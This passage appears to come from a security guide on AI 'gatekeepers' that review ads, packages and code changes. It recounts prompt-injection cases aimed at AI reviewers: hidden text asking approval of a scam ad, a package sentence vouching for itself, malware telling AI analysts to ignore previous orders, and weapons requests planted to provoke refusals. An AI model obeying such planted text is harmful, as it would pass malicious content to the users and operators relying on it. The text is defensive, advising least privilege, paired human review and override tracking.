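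Attackers have begun to write text meant to manipulate AI reviewers, although researchers have mostly documented attempts rather than successes. In December 2025 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reported a web page that advertised military-style glasses with a fake discount and fake comments. Hidden text on the page told any AI system reviewing advertisements to approve it. Unit 42 counted 24 separate injection attempts on one version, hidden in different ways. It calls the case a bypass of AI review in one heading, but says it knows of no confirmed success against a working advertisement checker.

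Software packages contain similar text. The Hacker News (2025) reported on an npm package, posing as an extension of a popular programming tool, that included a sentence assuring AI scanners that the code was legitimate. The package had been downloaded 18,988 times since it became available in February 2024, but that doesn't show the sentence worked, since many people install packages that no AI has examined. Koi Security's scanner flagged the package because of that sentence, as the company had trained it to look for attempts to manipulate AI tools.

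Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early malware sample, apparently a prototype, that also failed. It contained an instruction for AI analysts to ignore their previous orders, but the paper shows that some models did not comply.

Other attackers have tried to make the model refuse to work. The spyware that Schneier wrote about in June 2026 opened with a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons, according to SC Media. The security company Socket judged that this could disrupt systems that show a file to a model first, but that conventional detection would still work. An organisation would have lost security against this attack if it had replaced its conventional scanner with a model, but not if it had added the model after the scanner and treated a refusal as a reason to investigate.

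*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) measured how often models follow injections found on real websites. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of cases when they read the page as plain text, and less often when they also received its structure. Even this low rate can be enough for an attacker who publishes thousands of pages and needs only a few to work.

These reports exclude almost all successful injections. Researchers find an injection when a scanner or an analyst notices it, and an advertisement that fooled its reviewer looks from the outside like any other approved advertisement. One practical lesson from the Koi case is still that operators can use ordinary software to search for hidden text addressed to an AI reviewer and send those items to a person, since honest authors rarely write such text.

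### Signs that security is falling

An operator can detect **excess privilege** before any attack by listing every tool, credential and storage area the gatekeeper can reach, and comparing the list with what it needs to return a verdict. Any access it doesn't need is a possible way in. Once the system is running, the operator should look for actions other than verdicts, and for unexplained failures in neighbouring jobs. Working from outside Cline, Khan found such failures in the company's nightly builds, and the first occurred more than a week before Cline removed the bot.

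It is easiest to tell whether replacing an existing check with a gatekeeper would weaken security while both are still running. Suppose a company gives the same 200 seeded harmful changes to its human reviewer and to the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper catches 180 and the reviewer 160, but the reviewer catches 15 of the 20 that the gatekeeper misses. Together they miss only 5, so removing the reviewer would quadruple the misses to 20, even though the gatekeeper catches more on its own. If the company does replace the reviewer, it can still send them a random sample of the changes the gatekeeper approves, along with some seeded harmful ones, to see what they would have caught.

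Reviewers who trust the model too much may check the changes it approves less carefully. The operator can detect this by measuring how long reviewers spend on approved changes and how many seeded flaws they find in them. If both figures are well below those for changes without a verdict, the model is in effect approving changes when it was only supposed to advise.

This may do little harm with ordinary errors. In the invented case at the start of this section, the human reviewer alone misses 20%. With the gatekeeper in front, the two would miss 2% if their errors were independent and the reviewer stayed attentive, and 10% if the reviewer accepted every approval. But an adaptive attacker who gets past the gatekeeper 90% of the time would succeed 90% of the time if the reviewer accepted every approval, compared with 18% if the reviewer stayed attentive and 20% if the reviewer worked alone.

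When a gatekeeper raises many false alarms, people work around it. They dismiss alerts within seconds, use the override more often, or ask for exemptions that cover whole teams. Cloudflare tracks its overrides, so it could see an increase. The operator should also count exemptions, because an exempted team produces no alerts or overrides and so appears to have no problems with the gatekeeper.

### A decision table

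The table assumes that the gatekeeper can only return a verdict. If it can also run commands or use credentials, the operator should remove those powers first.

| Role | Can the harm be undone? | Existing check | Suggested decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Yes or no | Human review | Add it, and measure whether people stay attentive |
| Approver | Yes | None, or approval by habit | Use it |
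| Approver | Yes | Careful human review | Run both, and replace people only where they catch little that the model misses |
| Approver | No | None | Forbid or delay the action by rule, and let the model only veto |
| Approver | No | Careful human review | Keep the person, and let the model only veto |
| Triage filter | Yes | A backlog that nobody reads | Use it, and audit the items it closes |
| Triage filter | No | Analysts who read every item | Let it decide the order of review, but not close items |

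Some harm can be undone if somebody notices it soon enough. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can restore a deleted database if staff notice the loss within that time. It can't recall a stolen customer list, however soon staff notice the theft, so a gatekeeper that approves both kinds of action may need a separate row of the table for each.
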